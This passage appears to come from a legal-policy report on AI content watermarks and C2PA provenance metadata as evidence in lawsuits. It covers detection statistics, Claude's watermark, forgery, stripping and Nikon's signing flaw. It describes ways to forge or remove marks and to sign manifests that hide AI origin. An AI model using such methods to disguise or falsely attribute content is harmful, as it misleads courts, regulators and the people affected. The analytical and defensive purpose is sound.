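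The lists change at every step, so a reader sees no favourite words. A detector with the key can regenerate each list and count the green tokens, without needing the model or the prompt. Let n be the number of tokens in the text, γ the share of the vocabulary on each green list, and g the number of green tokens in the text. Unmarked text should contain about γn of them. The detector calculates how far the count exceeds that, in standard deviations:

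z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

Suppose the text is an email of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, and half the vocabulary is green at each step. Without a watermark, it would contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. If it contains 140, z is about 5.7, a score that about one unmarked text in 130 million would reach by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at z = 4, which wrongly flags about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. They detected 98.4% of marked 200-token passages from a small model.

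These false-positive rates assume that token colours are independent, like coin tosses. A person who repeats a phrase breaks that assumption, because a phrase that happens to be green is green every time. The detector can avoid most of the problem by counting each repeated phrase only once.

The marked passages that the detector missed were typically ones the model had memorized from its training data. When a model has memorized a passage, the next word is nearly certain and the bonus can't change it. A watermark would therefore do little to help the news publishers with their most serious complaint, since an answer that copied an article word for word would be among the hardest to detect.

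### The tournament in SynthID-Text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, the watermark Google uses in Gemini's text. The watermark draws several candidate words from the model's own probabilities and selects one through a competition between them, rather than adding a bonus to some words.

Suppose a model writing an email about a debt has reached "Your invoice is now". It draws four candidates, possibly with repeats: "overdue", "unpaid", "overdue" and "outstanding". The key and the last few tokens (four, in Google's experiments) determine whether each word scores 0 or 1 in each round.

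| Word | Round 1 score | Round 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| overdue | 1 | 0 |
| unpaid | 0 | 1 |
| outstanding | 1 | 1 |

In the first round, "overdue" beats "unpaid". The other "overdue" ties with "outstanding", and a random tie-break picks "outstanding". In the second round, "outstanding" beats "overdue", so the email reads "Your invoice is now outstanding". If the preceding four words were different, the scores would be different and "overdue" might win.

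The detector computes the scores of every word in a text and averages them. Unmarked text should average about one half, and marked text somewhat more. Most of Google's experiments used 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that size would need more than a billion candidates for every word, but software can calculate the result without drawing them.

The version of the watermark that Google uses does not change how likely each word is, averaged over the random seeds. Google compared user ratings of about 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses and found no significant difference. Google's paper also describes a version that is easier to detect but somewhat reduces the quality of the text. A provider's choice of version therefore affects how strong the evidence against it will be.

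*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) explains that images and audio are easier to mark than text because they offer many more small choices. Some methods hide a pattern in the random noise an image generator starts from, and the detector works backwards from the finished image to look for it. Others alter the part of the generator that produces the pixels, so every image carries the same hidden message.

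### Anthropic's decision to mark everything

Anthropic said in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that all Claude models launched from August 2, 2026 would watermark the text they generate, using a version of SynthID-Text. The company said it was doing this to comply with the EU's AI Act, but it applied the watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it by region. Plaintiffs outside the EU may therefore benefit from the watermark too.

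Anthropic has since extended the mark to many older models. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* currently lists models from Claude Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, including most models that customers reach through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how random the output is.

The list does not show when marking began for each model. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) recorded that the list still described Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as unmarked in late September, and as marked by November 8. A lawyer who tests something that Sonnet 5 wrote in early September should expect to find no watermark, and would need Anthropic's own records to know the exact date from which a missing mark counts as evidence that Sonnet 5 did not write a text.

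That lawyer could not easily run the test either. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, law enforcement, the media, independent researchers and European civil society groups, and private litigants are not on the list. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, noted in late November that most people still had no way to check for the watermark. If Anthropic is the defendant, the plaintiff could ask a judge for access, since Rule 34 covers testing as well as copying. Otherwise the most promising route may be persuading a regulator or a newspaper to run the test.

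Desyatirikov tried to find Claude's watermark without the key. The prompts asked Claude to write out a short phrase and a number, then choose one of four fruits. If a watermark is present, the digits just before the fruit should push the choice in a consistent direction. Desyatirikov ran ten versions of the test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said was watermarked, and found no sign of a watermark.

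A redesigned test used a forty-digit number and varied only the last digit. Changing that digit moved the share of Fable's answers naming its favourite fruit by up to 57 percentage points, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that were still unmarked. But the result was inconclusive under Desyatirikov's own plan, because Claude refused 44% of the requests to Fable and refused some digits more than others. An unmarked open model also showed a shift of about the same size.

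The best evidence came in November, after Anthropic began marking Sonnet 5. On the same prompts as before, the shift in Sonnet 5's answers grew from 12 points to 47, with no refusals, and its pattern closely matched Fable's. Haiku 4.5 still showed almost nothing, although Anthropic now listed it as marked too. So an outsider who sends Claude thousands of prompts can find fairly good evidence that a model uses a watermark. This method can't resolve a dispute over a single email, and Desyatirikov acknowledges that only Anthropic's detector can.

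### How often detection works

Anthropic has not published its detector's error rates. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) has the closest independent measurements. In September, they tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two models that anyone can download, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They generated answers to 500 prose prompts and 364 programming problems, with and without the watermark, and set the detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the unmarked texts.

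The detector found 39% of the watermarked prose on both models at 200 tokens, and 59% on Gemma and 56% on Llama at 400 tokens. On code it did little better than chance. Code leaves the model few free choices, and between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

These figures describe the method, not any company's deployment. Anthropic may use a stronger setting or a better detector, and Google distributes a trained detector that might have done better than the simple average used here. But Anthropic's models are also much more capable than Gemma or Llama. Dathathri and colleagues note that more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, which would weaken the watermark. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger without Anthropic's figures.

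Two other tests show how much detection results depend on the method and the threshold. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, ran another open-source version of SynthID-Text on 30 marked texts. The detector recognised 6 and classed the other 24 as uncertain. It also flagged 10 of 184 human-written texts that software had reworded. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, used a variant of the green-list method and detected 99.4% of marked texts of 200 tokens, with a threshold meant to flag only 1 unmarked text in 100,000.

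Tamim and Khan conclude that the text watermarks they tested are not ready for court. US federal judges assess scientific evidence using the five *Daubert* factors, which include a known error rate and general acceptance. They found that none of the three watermarking methods met more than two of these factors. They tested only 30 marked texts per method, so their error rates are rough, and a provider's detector might do better. But a judge can't assume that it does, so the side relying on the result would need the provider's figures for that detector.

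*Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) argues that a detector combining three published image watermarks would satisfy *Daubert*, though it counts its own submission for publication as peer review.

### What a result is worth

A detector's error rates show how much a result should change someone's mind. Suppose the log has expired and the user who took a dangerous dose of medicine has only a 200-token printout of the answer, which the provider says the user made up. The weight of a positive result is the chance of getting it if the provider's model wrote the text, divided by the chance of getting it if the model did not. With the rates that Nemecek and colleagues measured, that is 0.39 / 0.01 = 39. For a negative result, it is 0.61 / 0.99, or about 0.6.

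These numbers, called likelihood ratios, multiply the odds someone gave before the test. If a judge thinks the printout is as likely to be genuine as not, the odds start at 1 to 1. A positive result raises them to 39 to 1, a probability of about 97%. A negative result lowers them to about 0.6 to 1, a probability of 38%. So a positive result would be strong evidence for the user, but a negative result would barely help clear the provider.

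| Test | Marked texts detected | Unmarked texts flagged | A positive result multiplies the odds by | A negative result multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemecek and colleagues, 200 tokens | 39% | 1% | 39 | 0.62 |
| Nemecek and colleagues, 400 tokens | 56–59% | 1% | 56–59 | 0.41–0.44 |
| Tamim and Khan, SynthID-Text | 20% | 5.4% | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| Luan and colleagues, 200 tokens | 99.4% | 0.001% | about 99,000 | 0.006 |

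The last row shows that a missing mark can be strong evidence. If a provider's watermark worked that well, and the text was unedited and came from a period when the model marked everything, a negative result would almost clear the provider. An innocent provider with a weak watermark cannot use this defence, even though the same weakness would protect it if it were guilty.

The starting odds matter as much as the test. If a judge had good reason to think there was only a 1% chance that the printout was genuine, a positive result would raise that to just 28%. The figure "once in 130 million" is easy to misunderstand for the same reason. It is the chance that unmarked text would score so high, not the chance that a person wrote the text.

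A yes-or-no answer also discards information. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, then at the rates in the first row, a score just over the threshold would multiply the odds that a text is marked by only about 14, while a score of z = 4 would multiply them by about 440. The detector would report both as "watermark detected". A court should therefore ask for the score itself, and for the scores of comparable marked and unmarked texts.

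A detector that is unreliable on single texts can still help estimate how many texts in a large collection came from a provider's model. Susser and colleagues compare this to testing wastewater for a disease instead of testing each person. Suppose a regulator collects 10,000 fake product reviews of about 200 tokens each, and a provider's detector flags 480 of them, or 4.8%. If the detector flags 39% of watermarked reviews and 1% of the rest, the share that came from the provider's model is (4.8 − 1) / (39 − 1), or 10%. But if it flags only 20% of watermarked reviews, the same 480 flags imply a share of 20%. The regulator would have to get the detection rate from the provider, which would look better if it overstated the rate, because the estimated share would then be lower.

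### What a positive result shows about the provider

Suppose the detector finds Claude's mark in the printout and nobody disputes the result. Anthropic's key was then probably in use when the words were generated, so Anthropic would struggle to argue that its system had nothing to do with them. But the mark does not show who asked what, or when. *Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) points out that someone could frame a provider by pairing a genuine answer with a false question. The user might have asked Claude for a scene in a novel in which a careless doctor names the wrong dose. Only the log, or another copy of the whole conversation, would show what the user really asked.

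A watermark also does not show that an output was unlawful or that the provider was careless. A marked paragraph might be false without being defamatory. To prove defamation or negligence, the plaintiff would need the same kinds of evidence as in any other case, and the watermark would only help rebut a provider's denial that it produced the text.

A watermark may not show that the model composed the text. Anthropic says that its watermark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". If Claude only corrects the spelling in a person's letter, the detector will probably find nothing, because Claude chose so few of the words. If Claude translates a libellous article, it chooses every word, so the translation carries a full watermark even though all the accusations came from someone else. When a model recites a newspaper article, the watermark is faint because the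 words are another writer's. The strength of a watermark depends on how freely the model chose the words, so it is often a poor guide to who is responsible for their meaning.

The error rates are also unreliable for heavily edited text. A 1% false-positive rate applies to text that has no connection with the key. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) gives the example of a person who reads a chatbot's answer and substantially rewrites it to avoid copying. The result may still be correlated with the key, so the usual guarantee against false positives doesn't cover it. The guarantee also doesn't cover text in which someone has kept most of a harmless marked answer and inserted a harmful sentence. The detector may correctly attribute most of that passage to the provider's model but mislead readers about who wrote the harmful sentence.

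### One key or many

Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that could identify a user, an organisation or a chat. The published SynthID-Text method is consistent with this, because it hides no message in the text. But as Nemecek and colleagues observe, a provider could give each customer a different key. It could then identify the customer behind a text by checking which key matched, even though the text contained no hidden message.

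Giving each customer a separate key would make a watermark much more useful in some lawsuits. In the Tennessee case, a key that belonged to the app company could connect an image to that company's account as well as to xAI. Separate keys would also let a provider, or anyone who obtained the keys, identify the source of an anonymous leaflet. That danger is a good reason for a provider to use one key for everybody, even though doing so leaves victims with less evidence.

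Trying many keys also produces more false matches. If a test wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts for each key, an unmarked text tested against 100 independent keys has a 63% chance of matching at least one. To keep the overall false-match rate at 1% across 10,000 customers' keys, the provider would need a threshold that only about one unmarked text in a million would pass for each key. The test would then miss far more marked texts.

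Desyatirikov's experiment suggests that outside testing may offer some evidence of whether a provider uses separate keys, although Nemecek and colleagues say no external test can show this. Fable and Sonnet 5 had matching patterns, as one would expect if the two models shared keys. If two customers ran the same prompts and got clearly different patterns, that would be some evidence of separate keys, but a provider that used special keys for only a few high-risk customers could still escape notice.

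Providers may also change their keys over time for security. They would then have to keep the old keys, because a new key can't be used to test a text marked with an old one. An order to preserve output logs, like Judge Wang's, would not obviously cover watermark keys or old versions of a detector. A plaintiff who expects to rely on a watermark should ask for both specifically.

Giving outsiders a detection key is risky too. Huang, Raffel and colleagues (2026), in *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models*, warn that someone with an unrestricted key could scan a person's public posts to find out which subjects that person uses AI for. They propose keys that work only on certain kinds of output, such as text on a particular topic. In litigation, such a key might let an expert test medical answers without being able to test everything else the provider's users had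 published.

### Copies the provider does not control

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can run a copy. SynthID-Text is part of the software that picks each word, not the weights, so whoever runs the copy can leave it out or use their own key. The company's detector would then find nothing, even though the company made the model. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) argues that a watermark in an open model should survive later changes to the weights, which would require a different method from SynthID-Text.

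So for an open model, a missing watermark is very weak evidence of whose model wrote a text. A company that publishes weights and runs its own chatbot could truthfully report that its detector found no watermark in a harmful text, and a careless reader might conclude that another company's model wrote it.

A detector can also attribute text to the wrong provider. If a company trains a new model on another provider's watermarked output, the new model may pick up traces of the watermark, and its own text could then test positive. Tamim and Khan give this as a reason courts may find it hard to attach a stable error rate to a positive result. The first provider could test this explanation by running its detector on a large sample of the new model's output, since inherited traces should appear in many texts besides the disputed one.

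### The forgery defence

A provider faced with a positive result could credibly argue that someone forged the mark or stole the key. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks like theirs are vulnerable to forgery as well as removal. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) explains that researchers call a watermark unforgeable if nobody without the key can feasibly produce content that passes the test. The text watermarks now in use do not come with that guarantee, and someone who wanted to discredit a provider or win damages from it would have a motive to forge its mark.

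The possibility of forgery matters most when the score is very unlikely to arise by chance. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody faked the mark in the disputed text. That hardly matters for a detector that already flags 1% of unmarked texts, and a positive result would still multiply the odds by about 39. In the example with 140 green words, chance alone would produce the score once in 130 million texts, but the result can multiply the odds by no more than about 10,000, because forgery is now much likelier than coincidence. An expert who tells a jury only about the chance of coincidence leaves out forgery, which is the explanation the provider will rely on.

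Forgery is more plausible if the only copy came from a plaintiff who wants a large payment, and less plausible if a stranger posted the text months before any dispute. A matching entry in the provider's log would be strong evidence against the forgery defence, but a missing entry would prove much less, since the log might have expired.

The claim that the key leaked is easier to investigate, though again mostly with the provider's own records. These might include a list of the employees and cloud partners with access to the key, any reports of a security breach, and the queries that outsiders had sent to the detector. A provider that makes the claim without producing such records is asking the court to take its word for it. If the key did leak, every positive result after that date becomes doubtful, including those the provider has given to regulators and the police. A provider would therefore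 probably prefer to argue that someone had edited the text.

If the provider runs the test, the other side also has to trust that it used the right key and the agreed threshold. Luan and colleagues have designed a method that lets an outsider check this without seeing the key. The method can't show that the key stayed secret, so even if the test was run honestly, the provider could still argue that someone else used the key to forge the watermark.

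## Signed provenance metadata and what it binds the signer to

A plaintiff with an intact file can check the signature on its manifest without the provider's help or permission, and so doesn't have to trust the provider to run the test. However, a manifest is much easier to lose than a watermark.

### The parts of a manifest

Suppose someone asks an AI image tool for a picture of rats in the kitchen of a real restaurant, and the provider signs the result. Under version 2.3 of C2PA's specification (version 2.4 followed in April 2026), the image's manifest contains assertions, a claim and a signature.

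Assertions are separate statements about the file. One might record that an AI model created the picture, and another might contain a thumbnail of it. According to C2PA, a signer can also include the prompt, reference images and settings. The prompt would be valuable to the restaurant's owner, but some signers, OpenAI for example, leave it out.

The one compulsory assertion in a C2PA manifest, called a hard binding, contains a hash of the file's bytes, which ties the manifest to that exact file. The hash can't cover the manifest, which usually sits inside the file, so the signer specifies which bytes to leave out.

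The claim names the software that produced it and lists the assertions, with a hash of each. It separates the signer's own statements, which C2PA calls "created" assertions, from "gathered" ones that came from elsewhere, such as text a user typed. The specification does not attribute gathered assertions to the signer. Version 2.3 lets signers list the record of how a file was made as a gathered assertion. A provider could therefore sign a manifest that contains "made with AI" and later argue that it had only passed the statement on.

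The software then signs the claim. Because the claim contains a hash of every assertion, and one assertion contains a hash of the file, a single signature protects both the assertions and the file. The signature comes with a certificate, in which a company known as a certification authority vouches that the key belongs to a particular holder. C2PA's trust system is built around hardware and software, so the certificate would identify the provider's image tool rather than the person who typed the prompt. People can add their own signed statements under a companion standard, CAWG's *Identity Assertion*.

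The signer should also get a time-stamp if it can. It sends a hash of the signature to an outside time-stamping authority, which adds the time and signs the result. The Content Authenticity Initiative, Adobe's group for promoting the standard, compares this to using a notary.

### How a checker tests it

A checking program first hashes every assertion again and compares the results with the hashes in the claim. It tests the signature with the public key in the certificate, then hashes the file and compares that hash with the one recorded in the manifest. If anyone has changed the protected bytes, the hashes won't match. A file that has passed through several tools may contain several manifests, and the program compares only the newest with the file itself.

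Passing the integrity tests doesn't show whose key signed the manifest. Anyone can create a key pair and a certificate with OpenAI's name on it, and the signature will pass. So the checker tries to trace the certificate back to an authority it accepts, normally one on C2PA's trust list. C2PA calls a manifest "valid" if it passes the integrity tests and "trusted" only if the certificate also leads back to such an authority. A manifest that is valid but not trusted is poor evidence against the provider it names, because someone else may have made it to frame the company.

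A certification authority can revoke a certificate, for example after a thief has copied the key. A file with a trusted time-stamp from before the revocation normally stays valid, so a provider can't disown its time-stamped images just by having the certificate revoked later. A file without a trusted time-stamp stops being valid when the certificate expires or the authority revokes it. C2PA leaves the online check for revocation optional because the query can reveal which file someone is examining. A checker may therefore approve a file without finding out whether the certificate has been revoked.

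A signing certificate can expire before a lawsuit ends. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) describe an image from a pilot project of Arizona's Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. An expert could still test the signature with the public key in the file, but would have to explain to a jury why the ordinary tools rejected it.

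They also found that someone can swap one time-stamp for another without detection, because the signed data doesn't refer to the time-stamp. An honest authority stamps only the current time, so a swap can make a signature look newer but not older. A newer date could still mislead a court. If the provider received a warning in March about fake restaurant pictures, moving an image's apparent date from February to April would make the provider look careless.

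People may take a valid manifest to show any of the following, but the checker doesn't test the last one.

| Conclusion | Does the checker test it? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The file is unchanged since signing | Yes, apart from the bytes the signer left out | Someone alters the unprotected bytes |
| A named key signed it | Yes, if the certificate leads back to the trust list | Someone steals the key, or the checker ignores a revocation |
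| The statements in it are true | No | The signer lies, makes a mistake or omits something |

Golaszewski and colleagues demonstrated the problem with unprotected bytes using a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which leaves the location data outside the hash. They changed the location, and an approved checker displayed the false one without a warning. The C2PA specification offers a partial answer, because it makes the signer responsible for a location only if the signer includes it as a created assertion, but few people looking at a map on a checking website would know that.

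C2PA leaves readers to decide whether to believe the signed statements, based on who signed them and whatever else they know. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that no cryptographic check can reveal events that nobody recorded.

### Why a provider can hardly deny its signature

The lack of a truth check matters less when the signer is the defendant. If a provider's manifest records that its tool made the rat picture, the restaurant's owner doesn't need to trust the provider, because the provider had little reason to invent a statement that could be used to sue it. A manifest that helps the provider deserves more suspicion.

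Unlike OpenAI's watermark, a manifest can also show whether the tool created an image or only edited it. C2PA's vocabulary has separate entries for creating, opening and editing a file, and a signer can mark which of those steps used AI.

Denying one's own signature is called repudiation. A provider that wants to repudiate a trusted signature has to argue that someone stole its key or that its software signed something it shouldn't have, because a signature, unlike a watermark, can't realistically appear by coincidence or be forged without the key.

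If either argument is true, the provider's own records should contain evidence of it. A company that discovers a theft would normally tell its certification authority, have the certificate revoked and switch to a new key. If it keeps signing with the same key for another year and first mentions the theft in its answer to a lawsuit, a judge will probably not believe it. Revocation also invalidates every file the company signed with that key and did not time-stamp. This gives an honest company a reason to hesitate before revoking, and it discourages false claims of theft.

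### Nikon's faulty camera

Nikon's experience in 2025 shows that the faulty-software argument can be true. On August 27 Nikon released firmware that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs, and by September 4 it had confirmed a serious flaw found by the photographer Adam Horshack. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, he copied a raw file from a camera without the signing feature onto the Z6 III's memory card, then used the multiple-exposure mode to combine it with a neutral image, such as a black frame. The camera signed the result as its own photograph, so he never needed to extract the key. He later got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

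Nikon suspended the service and told users it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the feature, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Honest photographers lost their credentials along with Horshack, because nothing in the certificates distinguished his images from theirs. After the suspension, cameras that already had certificates could still sign pictures unless their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud service.

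The checkers were a bigger problem. By default they did not check for revoked certificates, so they kept accepting Horshack's images unless he forced that check. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025, two months after Nikon's announcement. More than six months later, they found that Adobe's checker still accepted the signature on an AI image from the camera, while another checker rejected it. Neither reported the revocation. Horshack thought Nikon had done "everything they possibly could".

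Revocation also works badly when the flaw existed before the revocation. Under C2PA's rules, a fake with a trusted time-stamp earlier than the recorded revocation date would normally still pass validation, unless the authority backdated the revocation.

An AI provider's image tool could have a similar flaw that let users upload any picture and have it signed as newly generated. The provider would then have a real defence against the restaurant's owner. But it would have to use its own bug reports and software versions to prove that the flaw existed on the day of the signature, and explain what it had done about the other files.

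### A stripped image in court

Suppose the user posts the rat picture on a social network, which compresses the file and drops the manifest. C2PA acknowledges that its system offers no protection against complete removal of the manifest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) asserts that most ways of uploading a file strip manifests, but gives no measurements, so it is hard to say how often any particular platform strips them.

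A year later the restaurant's owner sues the provider, which says it can't tell whether its system made the picture. The owner has only the copy from the social network. The missing manifest doesn't help the provider, because the platform would have removed it anyway, but the owner needs some other way to connect the picture to the provider.

| What may survive | Who has it | What it would show |
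|---|---|---|
| The original download, with its manifest | The user | The provider's key signed this exact file, as anyone can check |
| A watermark in the posted copy | Anyone with the copy, though often only the provider can read it | The provider's system processed the image |
| A stored copy of the manifest | The provider, or a company that stores manifests for it | What the provider signed |
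| The stored image and generation log | The provider | The account, request and time, and the original picture for comparison |

The original download is the best evidence, but the user may have deleted it, and anyone facing a claim for spreading a damaging fake has a reason not to search thoroughly. If the user hands it over, the lawyers must exchange the file itself, because converting it to another format for discovery, or printing it, would break the link between the manifest and the image.

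C2PA's specification also provides a way, called a soft binding, to reconnect a stripped file to its manifest. The signer stores a copy of the manifest in a searchable database and either records a fingerprint of the image or hides a watermark in it. Someone who finds a stripped copy can use the fingerprint or watermark to look up the manifest. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* favours combining a watermark with a manifest, because a watermark contains little information but may last long enough to lead back to the fuller record.

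The signature on the recovered manifest would prove that the provider signed an image, but the owner would still have to prove that it was this one. The manifest contains a hash of the original file, which no longer matches because the social network changed the bytes. A checker has to reject the file and manifest as a pair, because a mismatch can mean either that someone altered the file or that the search returned the wrong manifest.

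A thumbnail in the manifest would help a lot, because the signature covers it and a jury could compare it with the posted picture. The original image from the provider's storage would be even better. An expert could confirm that it matches the signed hash, and the jury could see that the posted copy shows the same rats in the same kitchen. The provider might object that someone designed an image to produce a false fingerprint match. That is possible in principle, but hard to believe if the two pictures differ only in compression.

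The provider's records could restore the link if it kept them. Soft bindings are optional, and a provider that deletes an image after 30 days may have neither the image nor the manifest by the time anyone sues. The owner should ask for stored manifests and fingerprint indexes by name, as well as logs, because a provider might keep them in separate systems with different deletion schedules.

### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

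An image can also have a valid manifest that omits its AI origin. In March 2026, Nemecek, He and colleagues showed in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that such a manifest is easy to produce. They generated 500 images with the open model Stable Diffusion XL and watermarked each one invisibly with Meta's Pixel Seal. Then they signed the same images with two different manifests. The accurate manifest recorded that an AI model had created the image, while the misleading one recorded only an edit in a program called "PhotoEditor/2.0" and left out the field that discloses AI.

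All 500 images with the misleading manifest passed the cryptographic checks and still had a readable watermark. The researchers also uploaded three versions of one image to the public Content Credentials Verify website. The site reported no credentials for the version without a manifest. It identified the version with the honest manifest as AI-generated, but for the one with the misleading manifest it described a human edit and didn't mention AI. It did warn that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made the certificate themselves.

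Their proposed solution is to read both signals and compare them.

| Manifest | AI watermark | Result of the cross-check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or invalid | Not found | No information |
| Missing or invalid | Found | Evidence of AI, with no signed history |
| Valid | Not found | The manifest is the only evidence |
| Valid, discloses AI | Found | The two agree |
| Valid, does not disclose AI | Found | Contradiction |

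Nemecek and colleagues tested the cross-check on 3,500 images, including 1,500 that they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. It classified every image correctly, but this result depended on the Pixel Seal watermark surviving the damage. At least 90% of the watermark's bits were still correct in every image, and the detector required only 75%. They acknowledge that with a weaker watermark, some contradictions would have looked like ordinary signed photographs.

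The experiment shows that the format permits such contradictions, but not how often commercial software produces them. The researchers suggest that someone could open a watermarked AI image in Photoshop, edit it lightly and export it with a trusted signature, but they did not test this. Version 2.3 of the specification requires an ordinary manifest to record that the software either created or opened the file. The misleading manifest, as printed in the paper, records neither, so a strict checker might reject it. A forger could probably avoid this by recording that the editor had opened an existing image.

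The term "authenticated fake" is too strong for some files whose watermark and manifest contradict each other. If a photographer removes a lamppost from a genuine photograph with an AI tool that adds a watermark, then finishes the job in an ordinary editor, the final manifest may record only the last edit. The photograph isn't a fake just because its manifest is incomplete. A contradiction is a reason to find out what happened, starting with the maker of each signal.

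In a lawsuit, the manifest and the watermark may point to different companies. The manifest is the editing company's statement about its own software, while the watermark connects the image to the AI provider. Both can be accurate. The AI provider can't use the editing company's manifest to prove that a human made the picture, since that company may have had no way of knowing. The contradiction would be much more damaging if the AI provider had signed the misleading manifest itself, because its watermark would be evidence against a statement it had signed.

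Cross-checking a file's signed manifest against its watermark requires only a manifest checker and a watermark detector. If only the provider can read its watermark, a court will need the provider to run the detector.

Most AI images may never have had a manifest to compare. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey by Rijsbosch and others, which found that only 18% of AI image generators used C2PA-type labelling and 38% had adequate watermarking.

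### Who runs the standard

Dublin Core describes C2PA as a project of the Joint Development Foundation, with a steering committee of founding members and other large technology and media organisations. Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon take part. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was joining the committee, and C2PA announced in July 2026 that TikTok had joined too. So some of the companies whose signatures might be used against them also help write the rules for those signatures. TikTok's membership could help plaintiffs if it leads the platform to preserve more manifests, though joining doesn't show that it will.

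C2PA also controls the trust list, through a conformance programme that approves products and certification authorities. C2PA says that only approved products can get certificates from the authorities on the list. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, a certificate records the product's assurance level, a grade based on the security of its design. A lawyer could use that grade to challenge a claim that the signing key was easy to steal.

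Older files may come under a different trust list. According to IPTC (2025), a standards body for news media, C2PA planned to freeze its interim trust list on January 1, 2026, but to keep treating files as valid under the old rules if their signers had used a current certificate. Two genuine images from the same provider could therefore get different labels only because the provider signed one before joining the new programme.

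Supporters and critics disagree about how much the programme's approval is worth. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares it to Bluetooth and Wi-Fi certification, and says it gives baseline assurance that products are secure and work together. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that approval rests largely on what companies report about themselves, and that nobody examines the product's workings or source code. Trust Over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025) supports part of this criticism, saying that the first phase relied on participants' own assertions because audits were complex and C2PA wanted to start quickly. That was a defensible way to launch a programme, but it gives a court little reason to treat approval as independent testing.

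Golaszewski and colleagues say that C2PA version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporate some of their suggestions, though version 2.4 did not address any of their remaining concerns. They still advise against relying on C2PA for legal evidence.

That is good advice for a court that would otherwise accept a green tick from a website. It is less persuasive in a case against the signer, because none of the flaws they describe would let an outsider produce a provider's signature without its key or software. They also call the underlying cryptography "battle tested". The flaws mainly affect the date, the unprotected data and the handling of stolen keys. An expert could deal with many of these by forcing the revocation check, naming the checker and its version, listing the bytes that the signature doesn't cover, and comparing the time-stamp with the provider's log.

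## Laws that require marking, logging and retention

The low survey figures for signed labels and watermarks come from a time when most companies could choose whether to mark their systems' output. China, India, California and the EU now require marks on at least some AI content. Their rules on logs are much more limited, so a company may have to mark a chatbot's answer but be free to delete the conversation that produced it.

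### The EU's marking rule

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The rule took effect on August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave systems already on the market until December 2 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The rule exempts tools that only help with standard editing, such as a program that brightens photographs.

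This law has already created evidence that might not otherwise exist. Nemecek and colleagues recount that OpenAI built a text watermark and explained in 2024 why it had chosen not to release it. OpenAI now marks ChatGPT's text in the EU.

But Article 50(2) only requires that content be detectable as artificial. The mark doesn't have to identify the company, the account or the prompt. Most of the provisions that would help someone with a complaint against a provider are in a voluntary document, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

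### What the Code of Practice adds

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026), though many are businesses that only publish AI content. The Commission's running list has 95 names in the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI. Article 50 still binds companies that haven't signed, but they must convince regulators that their own methods are good enough.

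Signatories promise to put both signed metadata and a watermark in images, audio, video and documents. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it gets only a watermark. Very short text gets neither, so a chatbot's answer of "eight tablets" to a question about a medicine would be unmarked.

The metadata must record whether AI generated or altered the file. The Code encourages signatories to add the names of the company and the system, but doesn't require it. The metadata may identify the product even without those names, because it must be digitally signed, and IPTC (2026) thinks only C2PA's format meets the requirements. A C2PA certificate would identify the signer's product.

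Signatories must also offer a free detector for content from their own systems, and it must be open to the public if the public may see the content. For watermarks in plain text, however, a company may limit access to "verified expert" users with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers. This is why Anthropic's preview is open to groups like these. Private litigants aren't on the Code's list either, but the list only gives examples, so a plaintiff's expert could argue for access. The restriction is also supposed to be temporary.

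The Code's most useful promise for a lawsuit requires the company to give users, on request, a digitally signed file of the detector's result, with a hash of the content, an identifier for the detector and the time. The owner of the restaurant in the fake rat picture could get such a file today, and the provider would find it hard to disown at trial. The Code doesn't require the file to include the detector's score or version, though. The company must also delete the uploaded picture immediately, so the owner has to keep the exact copy that the hash describes.

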